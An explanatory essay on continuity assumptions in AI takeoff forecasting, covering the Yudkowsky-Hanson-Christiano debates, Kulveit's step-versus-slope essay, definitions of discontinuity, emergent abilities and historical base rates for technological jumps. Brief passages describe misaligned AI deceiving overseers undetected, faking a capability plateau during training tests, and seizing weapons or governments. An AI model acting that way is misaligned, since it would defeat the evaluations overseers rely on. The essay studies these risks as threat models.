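# Continuity assumptions in AI takeoff modelling: many small acts or sharp turns

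## What continuity assumptions are and where the dispute began

A continuity assumption is a prior belief that an important quantity will pass through intermediate values rather than jump over them. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the quantity is most often the ability of the best systems. People who hold the assumption expect that before anyone builds a machine able to outthink all of humanity, there will be machines that fall a little short of that, and weaker ones before those. People who reject it expect machines to stay useful but limited until a change in design or scale carries them past the intermediate stages, so that the first system able to transform the world arrives before anyone has handled anything like it.

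The assumption affects which AI safety work is worth doing now. If there are intermediate systems, researchers can practise on them and governments can react to them. Otherwise, whatever protects humanity has to be ready before the dangerous system exists and work the first time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is one that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all of it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or, more loosely, from modest to transformative effects on the world. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this dispute took place, calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it is over much sooner. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want,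 and a misaligned AI pursues something else.

A prior probability is the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the evidence particular to the case. A doctor who knows that one patient in a thousand has a certain disease starts from that figure and revises it when the test result comes back. The lower the starting figure, the more accurate the test has to be to convince the doctor that the patient has the disease.

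### From Good to Christiano

The idea of a gap is nearly as old as AI research. The statistician I. J. Good, then at Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, described it in the last two paragraphs of a lecture at IBM that was mostly about artificial neurons. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Good imagined a price of $100 million for the first such machine and thought the result might be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

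An intelligence explosion could be gradual, with machines contributing a little more to the design of their successors over many years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include stages at which humans still do almost all of the work. Good expected a short transition because he also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, people would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

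So by 1959 someone had already reasoned from a belief about jumps to a choice of what to work on. The weak point was there too, since Good offered no argument for the critical size beyond calling it probable. (Good's guess at the date, twenty years multiplied or divided by one and a half, ran out in the late 1980s.)

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" imitates the sound of something going up very fast. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate. He thought the increase would take weeks or hours and that one AI would pull far ahead of everything around it.

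Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared an AI that rewrites its own methods to an investor who uses the interest on a bond to buy more bonds. He argued that such a loop should either stall or grow explosively, because gentle growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also tentatively suggested that general intelligence has a threshold, since humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees despite small genetic differences.

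A reader objected that if nobody can calculate the course of a takeoff, as Yudkowsky conceded, nobody can rule out a gentle one either. Yudkowsky replied that you can know a target is small without knowing where the shot will land, and that the speeds people could comfortably follow are a narrow band of the possible speeds. This argument about priors has force if the speed of an AI's improvement has no particular tie to human speeds, but rather less if, as a commenter pointed out, human engineers do the early work and the AI continues to depend on a human economy for its parts.

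Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that each invention led to the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and that industrialisation did not happen at any single moment. Hanson doubted that takeoff would be local at least as much as he doubted that it would be fast. He could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources would improve its software faster than everyone else put together.

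The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for the gradualist view in 2018, on the grounds that a very powerful AI would come before an incredibly powerful one. He and Yudkowsky debated at length in late 2021, mostly in writing. Christiano favoured the gradualist view but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Kulveit's step and slope

Years of argument moved the two sides very little. *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), a short essay by Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, offers an explanation. It begins by comparing a step function, which jumps from one value to another at a single point, with a very steep slope. The two look alike from far enough away, but magnifying the slope shows every height between the bottom and the top. Kulveit calls them fundamentally different because only the step can represent a change of category.

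People who picture the step, in Kulveit's account, come to think in pairs. Slightly reworded, the essay's table runs as follows.

| Before the cliff | After the cliff |
|---|---|
| Systems without a core of general reasoning, which cannot think far outside their training data | General systems, whose abilities carry over to distant fields |
| Weak systems, which will not kill anyone and will not help to solve alignment | Strong systems, which could help to solve alignment but by default kill everyone if misaligned |
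| Systems that may be misaligned but are not competent at hiding it | Systems that understand their overseers well enough to deceive them without detection |
| Weak acts | Pivotal acts |

A pivotal act is a single deliberate act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a much safer one. A separate exchange that same month was about whether anyone should plan for such acts. On the step view, lessons from the left-hand column are a poor guide to the right-hand one, because trends break between them and methods that kept weak systems in line fail on strong ones. On the slope view, every row would have intermediate cases, such as systems that are somewhat better than people in some field but still bad at planning a catastrophe, and systems that try to deceive their makers but do it clumsily. Kulveit adds that none of this guarantees a good outcome, since developers might align each individual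 system almost perfectly and people might still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

Kulveit thinks that intuitions of this kind underlie a large share of disagreements about AI safety, including many that have nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. The rows are logically separate, so a person could expect AI's general ability to grow smoothly and its skill at deception to appear all at once. But Kulveit observes that people who expect a jump in one row tend to expect it in the others. Kulveit guesses that this is because the intuitions come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science in a certain way, so that single observations rarely shift them, and clever people can usually fit a new observation to the view they already hold.

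The evidence for this diagnosis is thin, consisting of a correlation that Kulveit reports without figures and the failure of Christiano and Yudkowsky to converge. The correlation also has a simpler explanation. Someone who believes, on technical grounds, that general reasoning is a single capacity which a machine either has or lacks will expect jumps in both power and skill at deception, whatever their temperament. Kulveit partly concedes this, noting that people who assume a jump in one variable soon assume jumps in others. The essay still contains a useful warning that when two people differ on every row, the cause may be a single premise, which they may never reach by arguing row by row.

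Some readers doubted that it matters whether progress is continuous. One asked about a system that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. That change is continuous, but it might as well be a jump for anyone who has to respond to it. Kulveit answered that a system able to learn so fast would probably have had capable predecessors, in a world already much changed, and that developers who control the training can slow or halt it. The reader then asked what would happen if someone thought of a radically new algorithm tomorrow. In that case there would be no capable predecessors, and developers would slow or halt the training only if they were watching closely and willing to stop. Kulveit thought this possible, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had frightened them.

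Another commenter said that what matters is whether the change is faster than people can effectively respond. That seems right, because a proof that AI will pass through every intermediate level would be of little use to a safety planner without some estimate of how long it will stay at each one.

The disagreement continued in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states their forecast for superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, called their viewpoint "binary" in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He objected that the book treats AI as either too weak to help much with alignment research or too dangerous to trust with it, which is in effect the second row of Kulveit's table. He expected AI to pass the human level in different skills at different times, and its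 failures to grow while people could still learn from them.

Yudkowsky replied by granting only Barak's premise that ability grows smoothly, at least for the sake of argument. He argued that people can observe a failure and learn from it at one stage, but that at a later stage "failure kills the observer". Methods that people have tested only in the earlier stage must still work in the later one, however smoothly machines move between them. On this account, the consequences of a mistake change sharply even if ability grows evenly.

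*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a reviewer of the same book who attributes the dispute largely to "specific empirical beliefs about how AI capabilities will progress". If the reviewer is right, evidence should eventually settle the dispute, but it will do so slowly or not at all if Kulveit is right about how deep the intuitions run.

### Two questions that come apart

Every row of Kulveit's table describes machines except the last, which describes what people do about them. Whether AI progress jumps is independent of whether humanity's course changes through single acts or through steering, meaning many small acts whose effects add up.

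A town on a river shows how the answers can differ. In a wet spring, the water rises a few centimetres a day for weeks and is easy to measure, yet which bank floods may depend on one engineer's decision to open one gate. Some years later, a cloudburst in the hills floods the river within an hour. Nobody makes a decisive choice this time, and most of the town survives because over thirty years its people cleared the culverts and moved the school uphill.

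Writers on takeoff often move directly from how AI will develop to what people should do about it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a fast takeoff leaves whoever has the first transformative AI in complete control of the process, so people must finish the technical work on alignment beforehand. A slow takeoff leaves the outcome mostly to ordinary competition between states and companies, so people should build up their capacity to influence policy. Kulveit likewise lists the choice between "steering forces" and pivotal acts among the consequences of one's continuity assumptions.

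The inference from takeoff speed to who ends up in control may be sound, but it needs further premises. A fast takeoff puts one actor in charge only if no rival is close behind and the actor can control what it has built. A slow takeoff gives many actors influence only if nothing shuts them out along the way. Yudkowsky's reply to Barak describes smooth progress that passes a point after which nobody can correct a mistake.

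A forecaster skips a step by concluding from the steady improvement of chess programs that no large deliberate act matters, or from the atomic bomb that nothing small does. To get from a prior to a judgement about which interventions matter without assuming the answer, the forecaster has to say at each point whether a claim is about how AI improves or how societies change course.

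## Stating exactly what is supposed to change smoothly

Nobody can check the claim that AI progress is continuous without first choosing what to measure, what to plot the measurements against, how often to take them, and how large a jump would count as a break. People who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same AI systems.

In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text. A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking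 mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure as a metric that rival companies could share.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Whether this is a discontinuity depends on choices that cannot be settled from the chart.

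### The variable, the axis, the data and the size of the jump

The variable that is supposed to change smoothly might be a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), general ability, economic output, or power over other people and institutions. Different measures can change by very different amounts, even between models from the same company. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. A plot of pretraining loss would show almost no progress from one to the other, yet GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. The difference is largely due to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

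Anthropic published its loss figures in December. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the gap for models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability rose about half as fast as that of the best such models overall.

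The choice of horizontal axis matters as much. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) objected that the bend in METR's chart had a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and one of its executives described the model released around the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, plotting progress against research effort instead of time would make the bend much gentler or remove it. Kulveit makes a similar point in *Continuity Assumptions* about the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose jump looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against time.

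A change of axis can also create a jump. One of Kulveit's commenters imagined plotting an AI's power against the computing power supplied to it. If the AI began to improve itself on the same hardware, the line would go straight up, even though the improvement took time. The right axis depends on who is using it. A developer who decides when the next training step runs can sensibly think in training steps, but a government has to think in months and years.

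OpenAI's figures cover 13 models over about four years, or roughly one reading every four months, so a steep slope between two readings looks just like a step. Combining companies' scores can mislead too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that the industry's best capability scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each just once and about twofold. People who tracked only the industry's best scores could easily mistake these for two accelerations of a single trend.

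Almost any curve has a jump in it if small enough jumps count. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compares pairs of Anthropic models that seemed to be earlier and later versions of each other. The models in each pair were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart on a capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay also had an AI redraw the chart with different trend lines, and the same points could suggest a jump, a steeper slope or both.

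It helps to decide in advance how large a change must be to count. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress when overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. The factor of two is debatable, but others would notice if someone changed it after seeing the results.

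### Three definitions

In mathematics, a function f is continuous at a time t if f(s) is as close as we like to f(t) for all times s close enough to t. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(s) − f(t)| < ε whenever |s − t| < δ. The definition sets no minimum for δ, which may be a microsecond or less, so a curve can climb from insect level to superintelligence within a second and still be continuous.

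This definition guarantees that intermediate levels exist, which Kulveit needs. But it can't be tested, because a continuous curve can be drawn through any finite set of readings. A commenter on another copy of *Continuity Assumptions* suggested a stricter condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits the rate of change: |f(s) − f(t)| ≤ K|s − t| for some fixed K. If someone commits to a K of 30 index points a year, a rise of ten points in a month refutes the claim. The disagreement is then about the value of K.

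AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's study of past technologies, defines a discontinuity by how many years early a level of progress arrived. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years but less than 100, and large if it is 100 years or more. It found historical examples of both.

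By this measure, OpenAI's bend is small. Nine months of progress at the new rate lowers log-perplexity by about 0.117, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. Even if that whole drop had come in a single model, it would have been about four and a half years early, less than half of what AI Impacts counts as moderate.

The weakness of this definition is that the result depends on which trend is chosen. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate keeps rising. AI Impacts acknowledges in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that its researchers use judgement to decide how to extrapolate. Counting in years also measures surprise rather than importance, so a tiny improvement can count as a huge discontinuity if the trend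 has barely moved for centuries. Even so, this definition is the most useful of the three for comparing AI with other technologies, and it is close to what many gradualists mean. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, for example, uses "continuous" for development roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff by its effect on the economy, reasoning that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. His test, as AI Impacts quotes it, is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one means 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.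 A world that passes the test would therefore have several years of unusually fast growth before output first doubles in a single year.

The test's great merit is that outsiders could settle it from published statistics. But *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that it can fail even when nothing about AI has jumped. If an AI sector begins as a thousandth of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%, total output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and over 400% in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins just after the end of the second year, and no four-year doubling comes before it, even though the AI sector has grown at a constant rate throughout.

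Output may also be the wrong thing to watch. An AI might gain control of weapons or governments while economic growth still looked ordinary, and the figures needed to settle the test would never be published. The test is clear as a forecast about the economy, but it could easily come too late as a warning.

### What became of "emergent abilities"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of cases. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did far better than chance.

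Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets all L tokens right is then p^L. The figures below are for a ten-token answer marked only as right or wrong.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
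|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A small increase in the first column, from 0.95 to 0.99, adds 30 percentage points in the last. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. It would probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions, and its examiners would conclude that it could not do the task at all.

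Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent, but their experiments supported the idea. When they counted wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict marking but set many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier work had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made an emergent ability appear in networks that reconstruct pictures, by counting only the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

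Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching might hide gradual gains. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, which also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. On the tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gives each option.

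A more serious reply is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps in a row, an AI that reliably manages only nine of them still fails to get in. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences, and they do not claim that real emergence is impossible.

Both sides can be right. The burglar's success arrives suddenly, but a person who had tracked the individual steps could have predicted it. Predicting it, however, requires someone to have identified the task and the right steps to track beforehand.

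Later researchers found abrupt changes that better scoring does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their results against pretraining loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which used exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. (This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's, which was measured on a different body of text.) The turning point remained when the researchers used continuous scores. Beyond that point, performance climbed gradually, so the curve has a sharp bend but no step.

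Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked whether a jump in capability would recur if the same model were trained again. They trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. They tested the models on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned a general method. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

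Zhao and colleagues then took an existing language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layer 80 times and trained it further on a mix of text that included 10% examination questions. The results again formed two clusters, one near zero because its models could not answer in the right format, and the other at or above the level of guessing. The clusters remained separate under a continuous score. The underlying changes were not all gradual either, since successful runs on addition appeared abruptly once a model had a certain minimum depth or width.

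*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* is probably the best account so far of how smooth trends and sudden abilities fit together. Its results are hard for a safety planner to use, because the odds change smoothly over hundreds of training runs and a company may be able to afford only one. The experiments used small models because large ones are too expensive to train that many times, and nobody has repeated them at the largest scale. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, but it measures a model's internal workings instead of its test results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps and leave others.

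### The AI that grows up in a day

A commenter on Kulveit's essay imagined a new algorithm that takes an AI from preschooler level to superintelligence in 24 hours. This example is a good test of all these definitions. The commenter did not think it realistic and meant only to show that an AI can satisfy Kulveit's definition of continuity without providing the benefits Kulveit expects from continuity.

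The change is mathematically continuous. By AI Impacts' definition, it is a discontinuity of about thirty years if progress at the earlier rate would have taken thirty years to produce it, and a large discontinuity if it would have taken more than a century. The change fails Christiano's test if world output then doubles within a year, because there has been no time for a four-year doubling first.

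Kulveit's answer that developers could halt the training makes most sense if ability is plotted against training steps. He imagines developers testing a model for deception throughout training. If its skill grows continuously, it cannot go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in a single step. If that change takes a day of training, developers who test every hour get 24 readings and can pause training for a month between any two of them, whereas developers who test only at the end get one. Another commenter asked how developers would know that the system was about to pass human level, since a misaligned AI might have reason to fake a plateau there. The readings could then stay flat while its ability rose smoothly.

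Another criterion is response time. One commenter wrote that continuous and discontinuous change become equivalent in practice once the change gets inside your "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Intermediate systems help only if, after the first recognisable warning, people have enough time to notice it, agree on what to do and do it before they can no longer correct the problem.

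The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, he thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe because humanity could use the time to coordinate and solve alignment. But how much time people need depends on who has to act. An engineer with the authority to stop a training run may need minutes and a parliament may need years, so a takeoff that is slow enough for the engineer can be far too fast for the parliament. A company that bases its safety plan on continuity, as Google DeepMind does, needs to estimate both how long the takeoff will last and how long people will need to respond.

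The commenter who raised the case expected the real transition to take a year or two and thought people would waste that time, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. Thirty years, the commenter said, would be "a different game". Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping in time even with two years, because AI might frighten people before it reached general human ability, by learning to manipulate them or for some other reason, and because useful but less general systems might weaken the incentive to race. By then their disagreement was less about the shape of the curve than about what governments and companies would do with two years, which no measurement of AI will settle.

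### Three common errors

A continuous takeoff can still be fast, though it is easy to read "continuous" as "slow", partly because Christiano himself used the label "slow takeoff". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that its author long misread the label, and that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one. Useful early systems can speed up the research that leads to stronger ones, whereas researchers get little such help in a world of sudden jumps. Christiano's four-year doubling would not feel slow to anyone living through it either, since it means growth at about six times a 3% rate.

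People also choose the smooth measure afterwards. After a surprise, somebody can usually find a curve that ran steadily through it. A commenter on Kulveit's essay wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares expect this of AGI: some curves will look continuous in hindsight, but nobody can identify them in advance, and they won't be the ones with the most practical impact. Kulveit replied that one could equally find jumps in dimensions that nobody cares about. He is right, and some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks and about 40 metrics, and researchers have run some ten model families on it, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that a few combinations of task, metric and model family would show a sudden improvement by chance alone.

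Finally, people assume that a jump in one variable means a jump in the others. Two broad measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no break like the one in OpenAI's perplexity figures, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. Someone who looked only at perplexity could have concluded that the abilities of OpenAI's models were now improving seven times as fast. METR tentatively suggests that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from writing more tokens before they answer.

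### A checklist

Anyone who claims that AI progress is or is not continuous should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which variable is the claim about, and why does that variable matter for the decision at hand?
2. What is on the horizontal axis, and can anyone slow it down?
3. How far apart are the readings, and could a steep slope fit between two of them?
4. Which past trend is the comparison, and how far ahead of it would count as a jump?
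5. Who would have to respond, how long would they need, and how much warning would they get?
6. Which of these answers did the person write down before seeing the data?

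## Setting a starting probability for sharp jumps from the history of technology

Before looking at AI, a forecaster can ask how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts studied this from 2015 to 2020, measuring each jump by how many years the new record was ahead of the earlier trend. The results give a starting probability, but it varies more than tenfold depending on how one counts.

### Ten events in 38 trends

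AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers asked for suggestions and collected about ninety examples of technological change that people thought might have been abrupt. They chose measures for some of these, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and ended up with 38 trends, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. They looked in each trend for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

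*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps, most of them in trends so noisy or sparse that a departure meant little. Only 14 were both robust and worth at least a century of earlier progress, and they came from ten events. These include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away. The others are the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor found in 1987. The list excludes some famous inventions, such as penicillin, which caused no jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of a trend based on dubious figures.

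Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound, and nobody knows how much less often ordinary trends jump. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some jumps, because they studied some trends for only part of their history. Grace also came to think that jumps were more common than she had supposed, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not been looking.

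### Years, records and progress

AI Impacts gives the frequency of large robust jumps in three ways.

| Counted by | Frequency | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.1% per trend per year | About a 1% chance over ten years |
| New data point | 1.4% of points | About a 13% chance over ten new records |
| Amount of progress | 14% of all progress in a trend | About a 14% chance that a jump carries the trend past any given level |

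The first two results are 1 − 0.999¹⁰ and 1 − 0.986¹⁰, assuming that every year or record has the same independent chance of a jump.

The yearly figure is low because it includes long periods in which almost nothing happened. According to Grace, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, and each of those years counts as a year without a jump. AI researchers set new records every few months. If jumps come from inventions, and inventions from research, then a decade of AI research offers many more chances for a jump than a decade of Neolithic building did, and the yearly figure is too low for AI.

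Counting by data points corrects for this, but the result depends on how often people measure. AI Impacts had figures for book production only every fifty or a hundred years, which leaves plenty of time for a jump between two points. Someone who tests AI models every week will collect ten data points in ten weeks, but should not expect a 13% chance of a century's progress in that time.

The share of progress is the best measure for a fast-moving field because it depends much less on the calendar or on when readings were taken. It also comes closest to telling a safety planner whether AI will pass through the levels just below the dangerous one or skip them. But 14% is an average over very different trends. In trends with at least one large robust jump, such jumps made up 38% of progress, and in the others they made up none. A forecaster who knew which kind of trend AI was would use a figure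 far from 14%.

### A less selective sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big" and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That makes 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to 10%.

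To turn this into a yearly rate, he took eleven of the technologies with big jumps and measured how long each had existed before its first one, counting from 1750 at the earliest. The average was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at all. Multiplying by 10% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, though he admitted he had no principled way to do so. Those figures imply about a 5% chance of a large robust jump within ten years.

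The agreement at 0.1% is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it depends on the guess that a third of the big jumps would survive scrutiny. A member of the AI Impacts team gave that guess a little support by pointing out that the two lists shared eight technologies, and that the team had found large robust jumps in three of them. The commenter also noted that Sempere's entries ranged from as broad as robotics to as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere inside it is much more likely than a jump in any one measure. Anyone using these figures for AI has to decide whether to apply them to the whole field or to a single measure.

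Both estimates also measure jumps in years of progress, so a fast-moving technology needs a much larger improvement to qualify. To leap a century ahead, a measure that doubles every fifty years has to improve only fourfold, while one that doubles every year has to improve by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about a million trillion trillion, which hardly anything could do. In the comments on Sempere's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah imagined a secret American project spending $1 trillion on AI when the largest projects cost about $100 million. It would be ten thousand times larger than its rivals, yet Shah put it slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. Jumps of three or four years could matter enormously in a field this fast, but AI Impacts did not count them.

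### How the jumps came about

Knowing what caused past jumps helps more than a bare rate, because one can then look for the same causes in AI.

Nuclear weapons are the most famous case of a sharp jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace mentions several likely causes. Physicists had recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so engineers could not start with a very weak bomb and gradually improve it. The United States also spent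 about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on the project.

The money and the new physics arrived together, which is a little suspicious. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a jump attracted the money. From about 1939, physicists mostly came to believe that a bomb was possible, and after that there was little point in spending small sums on it every year.

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often mean something other than how far the first bombs were ahead of TNT. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that Yudkowsky's analogy is with a single nuclear pile, which goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as people add material. That resembles an AI whose work speeds up its own improvement, which is a question for models of takeoff.

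The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a sharp jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When they could fly far enough, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, some 350 years ahead of the trend.

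Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to be very fast to go far. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplane to have carried a payload across had reached 288. The first missile able to cross was therefore bound to break the speed record by an enormous margin. Anyone who had plotted rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, although there was no sign of it in the record of transatlantic speeds. An AI that must master ten steps in a row before it can break into a computer network would be a similar case.

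Two other jumps have a less interesting explanation. In each case, somebody spent heavily on a quality that others had sensibly neglected. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was worth building. Its owners never filled the holds. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload because its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Perhaps someone could have built it earlier but had no reason to.

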